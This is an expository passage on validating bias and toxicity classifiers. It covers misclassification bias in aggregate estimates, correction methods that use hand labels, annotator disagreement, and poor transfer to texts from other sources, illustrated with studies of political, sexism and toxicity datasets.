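Many people who use a bias classifier do not care about any particular text. They want to know what share of a model's replies is biased, or whether one model is more biased than another. It is tempting to think that errors cancel out over thousands of replies. In general they do not. If *p* is the true share of biased replies, the share that the classifier flags is, on average,

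observed share = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

In the example with 1% biased texts, the observed share is 0.01 × 0.993 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%, which is three times the true share. Collecting more texts makes this estimate steadier but leaves it just as wrong. A researcher who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

*p* = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

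Comparisons between two models are safer, as long as the classifier's error rates are the same for both. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). With a recall of 0.993 and a false positive rate of 0.02, a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 9.7, and the ranking of the two models stays the same.

The ranking is no longer reliable when the classifier's error rate differs between the things being compared, which is called differential error. Suppose two chatbots each give a biased reply 5% of the time. The classifier catches 99% of chatbot A's biased replies, which are blunt, but only 70% of chatbot B's, which are insinuations. Its false positive rate is 1% for both.

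- Observed share for A: 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.9%
- Observed share for B: 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 4.5%

B appears to be about a quarter less biased than A, although they are equally biased. With 10,000 replies from each, a standard significance test would correctly reject chance as the explanation, because the classifier causes the difference. The classifier's accuracy would not cause concern, since it is 99.0% on A's replies and 97.6% on B's.

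High accuracy does limit the error in a model's observed share, which cannot differ from the true share by more than the classifier's error rate on that model's replies. If the classifier is 99.67% accurate on each of two models' replies, the measured difference between their shares can be off by at most 0.67 percentage points. Classifier error could then explain a difference of half a point, but not a large one. This limit requires the accuracy to hold for each model separately, which a single average over a mixed validation set does not establish. If one kind of text makes up a tenth of the set, the error rate on that kind could be 3.3% even though the overall rate is 0.33%.

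Deng and Ji report a large rise in fairness, from 0.74 to 0.93. If these figures were shares of replies judged neutral, the share judged biased fell from 26% to 7%. Chance would rarely produce such a gap even with only 100 replies per model. If the replies had not really changed and the classifier made no false positives, its recall would have had to fall from 99% on the original model to about 27% on the trained one. Ordinary sampling error in the validation score can't explain a drop that large, but a change in the kind of bias the model expresses could. The validation set provides no evidence about such a change because it came from other chatbots.

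### Misclassification in social research

Social scientists meet this problem whenever they use a classifier's output in a statistical analysis. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, demonstrate it with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Jigsaw. They used 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity and for whether the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Against the human labels, Perspective had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. It was more likely to wrongly classify a comment as toxic if the writer disclosed an identity, although the correlation between disclosure and such errors was only 0.12.

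TeBlunthuis and colleagues then ran the same regressions twice on the same comments, once with the human labels and once with Perspective's. When they predicted toxicity from identity disclosure and the number of likes a comment received, Perspective's labels led to a false discovery, a small negative effect of likes that was undetectable with the human labels. When they instead predicted identity disclosure from likes and toxicity, Perspective's labels obscured a direct relationship between likes and disclosure.

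TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that classification errors can do more than weaken a result, so a significant finding may still be wrong. Researchers often assume that errors can only weaken a result, which is true for simple regressions with one explanatory variable and random errors, but not in general. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested the assumption on simulated data, where they knew the true relationships, using classifiers of nearly equal accuracy.

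| What the classifier measured | Were its errors related to another variable? | Accuracy | Estimate when the researcher ignored the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanatory variable | No | 72% | Much too close to zero |
| An explanatory variable | Yes, to the outcome | 74% | Wrong sign |
| The outcome | No | 72% | Biased |
| The outcome | Yes, to an explanatory variable | 73% | Severely biased |

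The classifier with the highest accuracy produced the estimate with the wrong sign. TeBlunthuis and colleagues deliberately chose weak classifiers to see whether statistical methods could compensate for their errors, so the size of the bias does not generalize to a classifier with an F1 of 0.997. But even for that classifier, accuracy alone does not determine the direction or size of the bias.

A better classifier can still produce misleading results when the effect under study is small. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The software calculates these intervals as if every label were correct, so they reflect the number of texts but not the classification errors, and adding more texts narrows them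 around the wrong value.

The study of Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts that Pita cites shows how misclassification can distort a substantive finding. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) draws on 2,407 interviews about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of them, answer by answer. Ashwin and colleagues gave ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 written instructions and worked examples, then compared them with small conventional classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes. They set aside 200 interviews for testing.

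Averaged over 19 codes, the conventional classifiers had an accuracy of 0.969 and an F1 of 0.542. ChatGPT, the best of the language models, had an accuracy of 0.909 and an F1 of 0.414. Accuracy is much higher than F1 because many of the codes are rare. All three language models applied most codes too often, but by different amounts. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT would greatly overstate how secular these parents' hopes were.

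Ashwin and colleagues also checked whether the errors varied with characteristics such as refugee status, education, income and the sex of the child. The language models' errors often did, while the conventional classifiers' errors rarely did, and this changed the findings. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than their hosts did. In ChatGPT's coding, this difference disappeared, and parents of sons seemed more likely to have low ambitions for them, a pattern absent from the sociologists' coding.

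Far stronger language models have since replaced the ones in the study, and they might well do better on the same interviews. The results for the conventional classifiers are more informative. Their average F1 was only 0.542, which few people would accept as validation, yet regressions using their codes agreed with those using the sociologists' codes and were more precise because they covered more interviews. For estimating relationships, having errors unrelated to the speakers mattered more than having few errors.

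### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

A researcher can correct for misclassification without improving the classifier by hand-labelling a random sample of the texts under study and using it to estimate the classifier's error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains the best-known version of this method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The classifier labels a large number of texts, and annotators label a small random sample that the classifier has also labelled. The researcher then uses the average difference between the two sets of labels in the sample to correct the result for the large set.

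Suppose a classifier flags 13% of 10,000 replies as biased. Annotators label 400 further replies from the same source and call 32 of them (8%) biased. The classifier flags 48 of the 400 (12%), so it overstates the share by 4 points in the sample. The corrected estimate is 13 − 4 = 9%. The correction works however bad the classifier is, because a larger error in the share just means a larger correction, but worse predictions widen the margin of error.

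The benefit over using the 400 hand labels alone can be modest. Suppose the classifier's 48 flags in the sample included 20 false positives and it missed 4 biased replies, for an accuracy of 94%. The hand labels alone give a margin of error of 2.7 points, and the corrected estimate has one of 2.5. A refinement that gives the classifier's labels less weight does better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the formula for the weight:

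weight = N / (N + n) × Cov(human label, classifier label) / Var(classifier label)

*N* is the number of texts with only a classifier label, and *n* is the number with both a classifier label and a hand label. In the example, the weight is about 0.55 and the margin falls to 2.0 points. Reaching that margin with hand labels alone would require about 730 of them. With adequate samples, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as one based on the hand labels alone.

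How much a classifier can reduce hand labeling depends on R², the share of variation in the human labels that its labels explain. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of hand labels needed to estimate an average falls by a fraction of roughly R², so a classifier that explains half the variation halves the number needed. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) calculates that with an R² of 0.60 and predictions for 10,000 further people, 1,000 survey responses are as informative as about 2,174 responses without predictions. Increasing the number of predictions to 100,000 raises that figure only to about 2,463. For rare categories, R² can be low even when accuracy is high. The classifier that flags 2% of neutral texts, applied where 1% of texts are biased, is 98% accurate but has an R² of only about 0.33.

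Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some texts are more likely to be chosen than others. It replaces each text's label with

corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

where *R* is 1 if annotators labelled the text and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability that the text entered the sample. If annotators label 100 of 10,000 texts at random, π is 0.01, and each error they find counts a hundred times because it stands for a hundred texts. A corrected label can look absurd on its own. A text that the classifier wrongly calls biased gets 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. Averages and regressions over all the texts nevertheless come out right, apart from random error.

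This requires the researcher to know π, which must be above zero for every text. That is easy to arrange when all the texts are available before hand-labelling starts, but the researcher cannot correct the results for texts that arrive later from another source. The predictions must also be independent of the hand labels used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns that reusing the training data for the correction makes the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Egami and colleagues avoid this by splitting the hand-labelled texts into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others.

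One study tested a method that uses hand labels to correct estimates based on a language model's labels. It used 17 datasets with 100 hand labels each. On a toxicity dataset, where the language model was 57% accurate, using its labels alone put the estimated share of toxic texts off by 35 percentage points. The correction removed this bias, but so did using only the 100 hand labels. The typical error was 5.0 points with the hand labels alone and 4.9 with the correction. On a misinformation dataset, where the language model was 78% accurate, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

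*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on regressions, with four datasets and four models as annotators. On average, both methods came closer to the right answer than the hand labels alone, and design-based supervised learning usually came closest. But on one dataset it did worse than the hand labels at every sample size, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels.

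Sometimes the hand labels are enough by themselves. TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to analyse a hand-labelled sample before they build or adopt a classifier. If annotators had labelled 400 random replies from each version of Llama without knowing which was which, and had found 26% and 7% of them biased, the margins of error would have been about 4 and 3 points, small enough to detect the 19-point difference easily. This would have taken 800 labels, far fewer than Deng and Ji's researchers produced for their dataset. These methods would not have helped with the training itself, because they correct averages and regression results, whereas the reward required a score for every reply.

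They also take the hand labels as the truth, so any mistake that the annotators make consistently stays in the corrected estimate.

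## Studies of the people who supply the labels

Researchers can study annotators by giving several people the same text, or by giving one person the same text twice. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) did both in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist. When annotators saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their label 93.4% of the time. However, the three annotators for each dialect disagreed with one another on 34.1% of the comments overall.

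### Slips and stable differences

Annotators can label the same text differently because of an error or because they interpret it differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation noise, which comes from errors such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faulty software, from annotator disagreement, which comes from real ambiguity or subjectivity.

The repeated labels help estimate how much of the disagreement came from slips and how much from differences in judgment. Suppose all three annotators held the same view of every comment, and each gave the wrong label by accident with probability *f*. Two answers from the same person would then differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), and the three annotators would split with probability 3*f*(1 − *f*), which is one and a half times as large. People who contradict themselves 6.6% of the time would therefore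 split on about 10% of comments. The annotators actually split on more than three times that share, so most of the splits probably came from differences in judgment. This estimate is rough because the repeats covered just 96 comments.

In the same study, one Moroccan annotator called 33.2% of the comments sexist and another called 55.3% of the same comments sexist. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap, because all nine annotators scored between 95.3% and 100% on hidden test items with a clear answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a similar result for two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies, the kind of data that developers use to train reward models. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), certain pairs of annotators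 consistently agreed or disagreed, which random mistakes would not produce.

Researchers usually summarise agreement with a coefficient, because a plain percentage can flatter the annotators when one category is rare. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, recount a study of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. Most coders called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and the coders were unanimous on only 1.3%. Two people who each flagged 5% of tweets at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa (for two annotators), Fleiss' kappa (for more) and Krippendorff's alpha (which also allows for missing ratings) all correct for this in roughly the same way:

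coefficient = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, two annotators agree on 77% of comments on average and would agree on 51% by chance, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.53.

Most datasets keep only the majority label. A vote of two to one then looks the same as a vote of three to zero, and nobody can tell whether the outvoted annotator made a mistake or disagreed. A classifier that predicted every majority label in the sexism data would be 100% accurate. But it would agree with all three annotators on 65.9% of comments and with two of the three on the rest, so it would match 88.6% of the individual judgements.

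### Scoring a classifier against individuals

The 88.6% figure does not separate annotators' mistakes from their opinions. Gordon and colleagues devised a way to remove the mistakes first. Their method estimates each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same text many times without remembering their earlier answers. Their main example is Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments, in which four to ten people judged whether each comment was toxic.

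They begin with 100,696 repeat annotations, in which someone labelled a comment they had labelled before. If *r* is the rate at which people contradict themselves, then *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), and solving for the slip rate gives

*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

People waver more over some comments than others, so Gordon and colleagues sort the comments into 20 groups by the share of votes for "toxic" and estimate *f* for each group. In the 55% to 60% group, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *f* about 0.18.

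The next step is to work back from the votes to the primary labels. The observed "toxic" votes come from people who think the comment toxic and did not slip, plus people who think it harmless and did. Rearranging that sum gives

share of primary labels = (observed share − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, removing noise raises the "toxic" share from 60% to about 65%. Removing noise always enlarges the majority. If the minority's share of the votes is smaller than *f*, the method treats every minority vote as a slip and the comment as unanimous.

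Finally, they draw about ten labels for each comment in these proportions and score the classifier against every one. If a comment's primary labels split 65 to 35, either answer the classifier gives will be wrong for some labelers.

Gordon and colleagues use several measures, including ROC AUC, which applies to classifiers that give each text a number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They first scored an imaginary classifier that always gives a text the label most annotators chose. On an ordinary test set, this classifier would score 1 on every measure.

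| Task | Measure | Score against individuals, slips removed | Score against individuals, slips left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.734 | 0.697 |
| Toxic comments | Precision | 0.774 | 0.710 |
| Toxic comments | Recall | 0.494 | 0.413 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 62.6% | 49.1% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 91.1% | 90.1% |
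| Which sense of a word a sentence uses | Accuracy | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The recall of 0.494 means that about half of the "toxic" judgements came from people the majority outvoted. The score for word senses hardly changes because people rarely disagree about them, so the usual score is a good guide for that task.

Gordon and colleagues also tested a real toxicity model based on a popular design from a public competition. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 when scored against the majority labels to 0.726 when scored against individuals' labels, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Its precision was already low, at 0.527, and fell only to 0.514.

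The paper's best-known result, a drop from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two classifiers, not one model before and after the correction. The 0.95 is the ordinary score of the best published model, and the 0.73 is the score of the imaginary classifier, whose performance Gordon and colleagues treat as the ceiling for any classifier. That ceiling is firm for accuracy but less so for the other measures. The real model's recall is slightly above it, because a classifier can raise its recall by flagging more comments. A classifier whose scores followed the share of people who find a comment toxic could also rank comments better than one that outputs only yes or no.

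To check the method, Gordon and colleagues used 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, and treated each person's most frequent answer as their true primary label. The correction moved accuracy 27.4% of the way towards the value computed from those answers, and ROC AUC 35.5% of the way, so most of the effect of noise remained, at least on these comments.

The results also depend on how the annotators' slips are estimated. Many datasets have no repeated labels, and for those Gordon and colleagues predict each person's answers from the answers of similar annotators. On the toxicity data, this alternative gives a ROC AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. They acknowledge that they have no formal bounds on the method's errors, and that someone who wavers between two labels might accept either. They also acknowledge that the method gives every annotator an equal vote, which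 favours majority groups, and that the annotators may not resemble the people whom the classifier will affect.

### Who the annotators are

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, though Kumar and colleagues had deliberately included many that they expected people to disagree on. Other things being equal, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+, and 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others being targeted, perhaps because these people had become used to it.

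Demographic group explained only part of the variation in what people judged toxic. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score above which a classifier labels text as toxic. Setting a separate cut-off for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting one for each person improved it by 86%. A demographically balanced team of labellers would therefore still disagree a lot.

A majority vote can be especially misleading when a text targets a small group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that members of that group may be a small fraction of the annotators, so the others can outvote them on whether the text is offensive. This matters for Deng and Ji's classifier, which is supposed to detect prejudice against people from particular provinces. Deng and Ji do not say whether any of the researchers who labelled the texts came from those provinces.

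The evidence on whether people's political views affect the labels they give is mixed. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment run in the Netherlands and repeated in the United States, with about 2,000 people in each country. Participants read sentences about a party and said whether the party was for or against something, or took no position. Some sentences were explicit, such as one saying that Republicans want to make immigration more difficult. Others were vague, such as one saying that Republicans say many immigrants are crossing the border. Some participants saw the party's name, and others saw only "X".

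People's distance from the party on the left–right scale had practically no effect overall. Nearly everyone read the explicit sentences the same way. With the vague ones, most people inferred a position that the sentence did not state, and ideology had small effects that differed between the two countries and changed with the definition of a correct answer. Hiding the party's name did not reliably help. These results count against the idea that annotators' politics always distort their labels, but they suggest that personal views matter most where the text is open to interpretation, which is also where cases are hardest for a bias classifier.

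In *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020) tested the assumptions that labellers' own leanings do not affect their labels, that articles share the leaning of the outlet that published them, and that an outlet leans the same way on every topic. They labelled individual articles by hand and concluded that all three assumptions could fail even in a small dataset. The second and third matter when researchers save effort by giving every article its publisher's label.

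Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, traced a bias from the training data into a finished model. They had built the model to score how positive a Polish text is, from 0 to 100, using 10,000 social media texts, each rated by five of 20 annotators. On the test set, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the annotators' ratings.

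Plisiecki and colleagues then gave the model only the names of 24 well-known politicians. A neutral model should give all the names about the same score, but the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. Allowing for gender, names from the ruling coalition scored about three to six points lower than names from the opposition parties. The researchers removed the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, under 6% of the total, and retrained the model. The gaps shrank to about one to four points.

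So the bias came at least partly from those texts and their labels. It is less clear that the annotators' politics caused it. Fifteen of the twenty annotators answered two questions about their views. They were socially progressive and divided on economics, yet the model did not favour the left-wing party over the far-right one. Plisiecki and colleagues call the link to the annotators' views "not definitive" and suggest that a dislike of the government may fit the results better. Removing the texts removed their content about the politicians as well as the labels, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The estimates are also rough, because they are based on 24 names, only two of them women's. The correlation of 0.87 did not reveal the bias, because the same team had labelled the test set.

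### Wikipedia's editors as judges of neutrality

Wikipedia edits are a large source of neutrality labels that nobody had to commission. Wikipedia requires its articles to have a neutral point of view, and editors often cite this rule when they reword a sentence. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) presents the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, a collection of sentence pairs from such revisions. Researchers treat the sentence before the edit as biased and the sentence after it as neutral.

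The Wikipedia editors had a written policy and some experience. People with less than a month on the site made 15% of the neutralising edits, compared with 34% of edits in general. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) cites a check in which 94.4% of the changes flagged as bias-related were correctly flagged. This would be a good dataset if annotation noise were the only concern.

Each pair of original and edited sentences records one editor's judgment at one time, and a model trained on the corpus is not given the rest of the article. *Seeing Like an AI* notes these limits and adds that editors may disagree with each other. An edit shows only that somebody preferred the new wording. The edited sentence may be less biased than the original without being neutral, and sentences that nobody has edited may be biased too.

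Wikipedia's editors use the neutrality tag for several complaints, for example that a criticism is irrelevant or appears too many times. For *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (2018), researchers therefore asked crowdworkers to judge which of the statements editors had revised under this tag were worded in a biased way. The crowdworkers' agreement was not far above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.124). Experienced editors might have agreed more, because they know Wikipedia's policy better. Still, a classifier could predict the editors' revisions well even if most readers doubted that the sentences it flags are biased.

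### Keeping the disagreement in the data

If majority labels discard information, researchers can keep every annotator's label instead. They can train a classifier on soft labels, so that a comment that two of three annotators call sexist has a target of two-thirds. Or they can train it to predict each annotator's label separately, an approach known as perspectivism. Fleisig and colleagues predict how individual annotators would rate a text, then use the ratings predicted for members of the group that the text targets. Their model predicted individual ratings 22% better than the baseline, and predicted how much annotators' ratings would vary 33% better.

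These methods can preserve careless mistakes along with opinions. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to separate the two. Older statistical methods assume that each text has one correct label and rate annotators as less competent whenever they depart from it. An annotator from a minority group may therefore look incompetent for holding the group's usual view. NUTMEG instead assumes that each group has its own correct label for each text, and that an annotator either gives the group's label or answers carelessly. It estimates the labels and each annotator's carelessness together.

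Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators, whose true opinions they knew. NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method of the kind just described. The opinions of smaller groups were harder to recover. Five labels per text were enough to recover 92% of the minority's opinions when it made up 30% of the annotators, but fifteen labels recovered only 89% when it made up 10%.

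On real data, the method helped with politeness when Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by age, gender or education, but not when they grouped them by race. It made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suspect that annotators disagreed about the offensiveness of comments for reasons unrelated to their groups, such as whether they mind swearing in a compliment. The assumption that everyone in a group shares one opinion is too simple, and dividing annotators by demographics will not always capture the differences that matter.

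Bazaid and Zubiaga also compared training methods on their Arabic comments. Soft labels brought a model's predictions closer to the annotators' labels on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor perspectivism reliably predicted which comments people would dispute. Researchers therefore need to collect several labels for each held-out text to find the disputed ones, rather than rely on the classifier to identify them, and report the classifier's score on those texts separately.

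Classifiers with similar scores can also make different kinds of errors on disputed comments. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for each category) of 0.799, and the best Arabic model trained on the majority labels had 0.771. Both made more errors on disputed comments, but GPT-5.6 Terra tended to wrongly flag religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, while the Arabic models missed sexism that was implicit or sounded benevolent. A moderator could not learn about this difference from the F1 scores alone.

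### When a classifier agrees with the labels better than people agree with each other

Deng and Ji's classifier matched 99.67% of its validation labels. If about half the validation texts were positive, as their other scores suggest, its kappa with the labels was about 0.99. Human annotators who labeled sexism in Arabic comments agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, even apart from the difference in material. Combining several people's ratings cancels some of their individual errors, so a classifier can predict the combined label better than one person predicts another's. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study, a single rating had a reliability of 0.60. By the standard formula, an average of five ratings then has a reliability of 5 × 0.60 / (1 + 4 × 0.60), or 0.88, which makes a correlation of 0.87 with the average rating less surprising.

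Even labels combined from several annotators vary somewhat. When Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators labelled 96 comments a second time, the majority label changed on four of them. By Gordon and colleagues' formula, a classifier that always gave the panel's usual label would still get about 2% of such labels wrong. A score of 99.67% on similar material would therefore be too high, and a researcher who sees one on a contested concept should check the dataset before trusting the score.

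A near-perfect score may arise because the texts are unusually easy. The same nine people who split on a third of the comments were right 98.3% of the time on the clear test items, so a dataset made up of such items would show excellent agreement and probably an excellent F1. Someone may also have removed the disputed texts. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention an Algerian dataset that includes only comments on which all three annotators agreed. Gordon and colleagues object to this practice because people will go on writing disputed comments after the classifier is in use. The label may also be predictable from how the text was produced, as it might be with Deng and Ji's chatbot-written examples. Testing on texts from other sources can expose this problem.

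A fairly inexpensive check can help explain why the score is so high. Two new annotators could label 200 of the held-out texts without seeing the existing labels. If they agree with each other and with the existing labels on nearly all of them, the texts are probably easy, and the high score is real but is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on harder ones. If they agree on only 80%, the classifier must be predicting the labels from something these annotators miss or consider irrelevant. That could be a quirk of the chatbots' style or a strict rule the original labellers followed.

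### What a precise codebook buys and what it costs

A defender of the high score could reply that low agreement is often the researchers' own fault. Crowdworkers given a one-line definition will disagree, but trained annotators can agree closely if they have a precise codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels. Kumar and colleagues provide good evidence of this. They asked 225 people how they recognise offensive, hateful or toxic comments, and two coders who sorted the answers into five fixed themes reached a kappa of at least 0.9. Very consistent labels would be unsurprising if Deng and Ji's researchers had worked from equally clear rules.

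Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. They also cite a study in which moderators of one Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts, so experience does not guarantee agreement either. To produce agreement, the rules have to be specific enough to settle the cases that people would otherwise judge differently.

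When labelers follow a published codebook, labeling mistakes are easier to identify, other teams can repeat the work, and critics can read the definition and say what is wrong with it. A near-perfect validation score then supports the specific claim that the classifier applies this codebook to texts like those in the validation set almost as the people who wrote it would.

Annotation rules may settle a case in a way few people would accept. Roy, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias!*, complain, with some justice, that many "neutral" sentences in datasets drawn from Wikipedia are still biased. Their own dataset uses a four-point scale that depends largely on whether a sentence names or describes a social group. Their example is a statement by someone who "was raised by Lesbians" who often fought and were abusive to their kids. It gets the lowest score, and the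 version that says only "my parents" gets the highest. Annotators could apply this rule very consistently, but it would count against a person describing their own family, and a language model rewarded for following it might learn to avoid mentioning minorities.

Annotators can also agree closely because they are similar. Van der Velden and colleagues warn that people who share a background may agree on a reading that others would reject, and that a few coders at a university often supply the labels for everyone else. A high agreement coefficient then partly reflects whom the researchers recruited.

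Van der Velden and colleagues suggest choosing the approach to suit the research question. A study that compares the positions newspapers express needs a consistent standard, and strict rules with extensive training are a sensible way to get one. A study of how readers understand those newspapers needs to record how the readers differ. Deng and Ji's reward could serve either purpose. If it only has to discourage an agreed list of insults and generalisations about provinces, a codebook and a few trained annotators may be enough. If a high reward is meant to show that people from those provinces would find the reply fair, researchers have to ask people from those provinces.

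## Tests on texts from other sources

Held-out texts usually come from the same pool as the training texts, so a classifier can score well on them by using any feature that predicts the label in that pool. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut if it is unrelated to the social property being measured. Testing the classifier on texts where the shortcut no longer works can show whether it depends on that shortcut.

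In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers of political news on articles from outlets that were not in the training data. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. The website AllSides had labelled each article as left, centre or right, and only 3.1% of the articles had a different label from their outlet. A program that recognised every outlet and gave its usual label would therefore be right about 97% of the time, regardless of the articles' content.

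Baly and colleagues set aside 1,200 test articles from 12 outlets and trained BERT, an older relative of DeBERTa, in two ways. When the training data included other articles from those outlets, BERT classified 79.8% of the test articles correctly. When the training data excluded those outlets, it classified only 36.8% correctly, which is worse than always guessing the most common label (41.7%). The researchers had deleted the names of authors and outlets from the texts, but plenty of recognisable house style remained. In a separate experiment, BERT identified the correct outlet out of 73 for 80% of articles.

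Twelve outlets is a small sample, so the 36.8% is a rough figure. A training method that discouraged BERT from relying on the outlet raised its accuracy on unseen outlets to 51.4%, which shows that the articles did contain some usable evidence of political leaning.

A random split gives the training and held-out sets the same mix of outlets, so a shortcut that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. The shortcut fails only under distribution shift, when the texts people later classify differ from those used for validation.

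### Politicians, columnists and ordinary users

By 2013, several papers had reported accuracies above 90% in classifying Twitter users as Republicans or Democrats. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) suspected that these studies had used people who were unusually easy to classify. They collected tweets from 397 politicians, 1,837 people who stated their politics in their profiles, and 262 more typical users who mentioned politics without declaring a side. Crowdworkers labelled the typical users after reading up to ten of each person's political tweets.

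Cohen and Ruths trained and tested the same kind of classifier within each group. Its accuracy was 91% for politicians, 84% for people with declared politics and 68% for typical users. Since 60% of the typical users were Democrats, 68% is only a little better than always guessing "Democrat". Poorer labels may explain some of the decline, because ten tweets are limited evidence of a user's politics. When they trained on one group and tested on another, they reported accuracy between 54% and 72% in their results table, but also gave a figure of 11% in the text. The groups used quite different language. The hashtag #obamacare ranked fifth among politicians and 4,113th among typical users.

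In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues tested a classifier on texts that differed more from its training data. They trained it to tell Democratic from Republican speeches in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of the US Congress. On other speeches its ROC AUC was 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5. It fell to 0.67 for telling articles in Salon, a left-leaning website, from those in Townhall, a right-leaning one. On two political wikis, one liberal and one conservative, it was 0.49. They always trained and tested on texts from the same year, so changes in vocabulary over time cannot explain the drop.

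Yan and colleagues asked whether the classifier had failed to adapt or whether partisanship meant something different in each source. When they added Congressional speeches to a training set of Salon and Townhall articles, performance on other articles from the two websites never improved and usually got worse. They concluded that its meaning does differ between sources. That is plausible, but only one website represented each side, so a classifier could learn to tell the two apart by house style, and speeches would not help with that either.

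The classifier's scores on held-out speeches helped predict which topics it would transfer well on. On the five topics where it did best on those speeches, including taxes, health insurance and climate change, its AUC on Salon and Townhall was 0.82, compared with roughly 0.65 on the topics where it did worst.

A classifier trained on House members' speeches also identified their party from their press releases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. This was an easier test, since each prediction used all the text collected from one member. But within each party, the classifier's probabilities were barely related to how liberal or conservative the members' voting records were. The probabilities that Deng and Ji used as a reward could be just as uninformative about degrees of neutrality.

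### Twelve political datasets

Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, gathered 12 datasets of American political texts, including news articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset and tested it on the others. One model they used was DeBERTa-v3-base, which Deng and Ji also started from. The table shows its F1 for the five datasets that have only "left" and "right" labels, where guessing would score about 50.

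| Training data | F1 on held-out texts from the same dataset | Average F1 on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast descriptions | 99.8 | 45.0 |
| Statements written by GPT-4 | 99.2 | 56.5 |
| News articles | 82.1 | 55.3 |
| Politicians' tweets | 65.8 | 51.4 |
| Party platforms | 57.8 | 38.7 |

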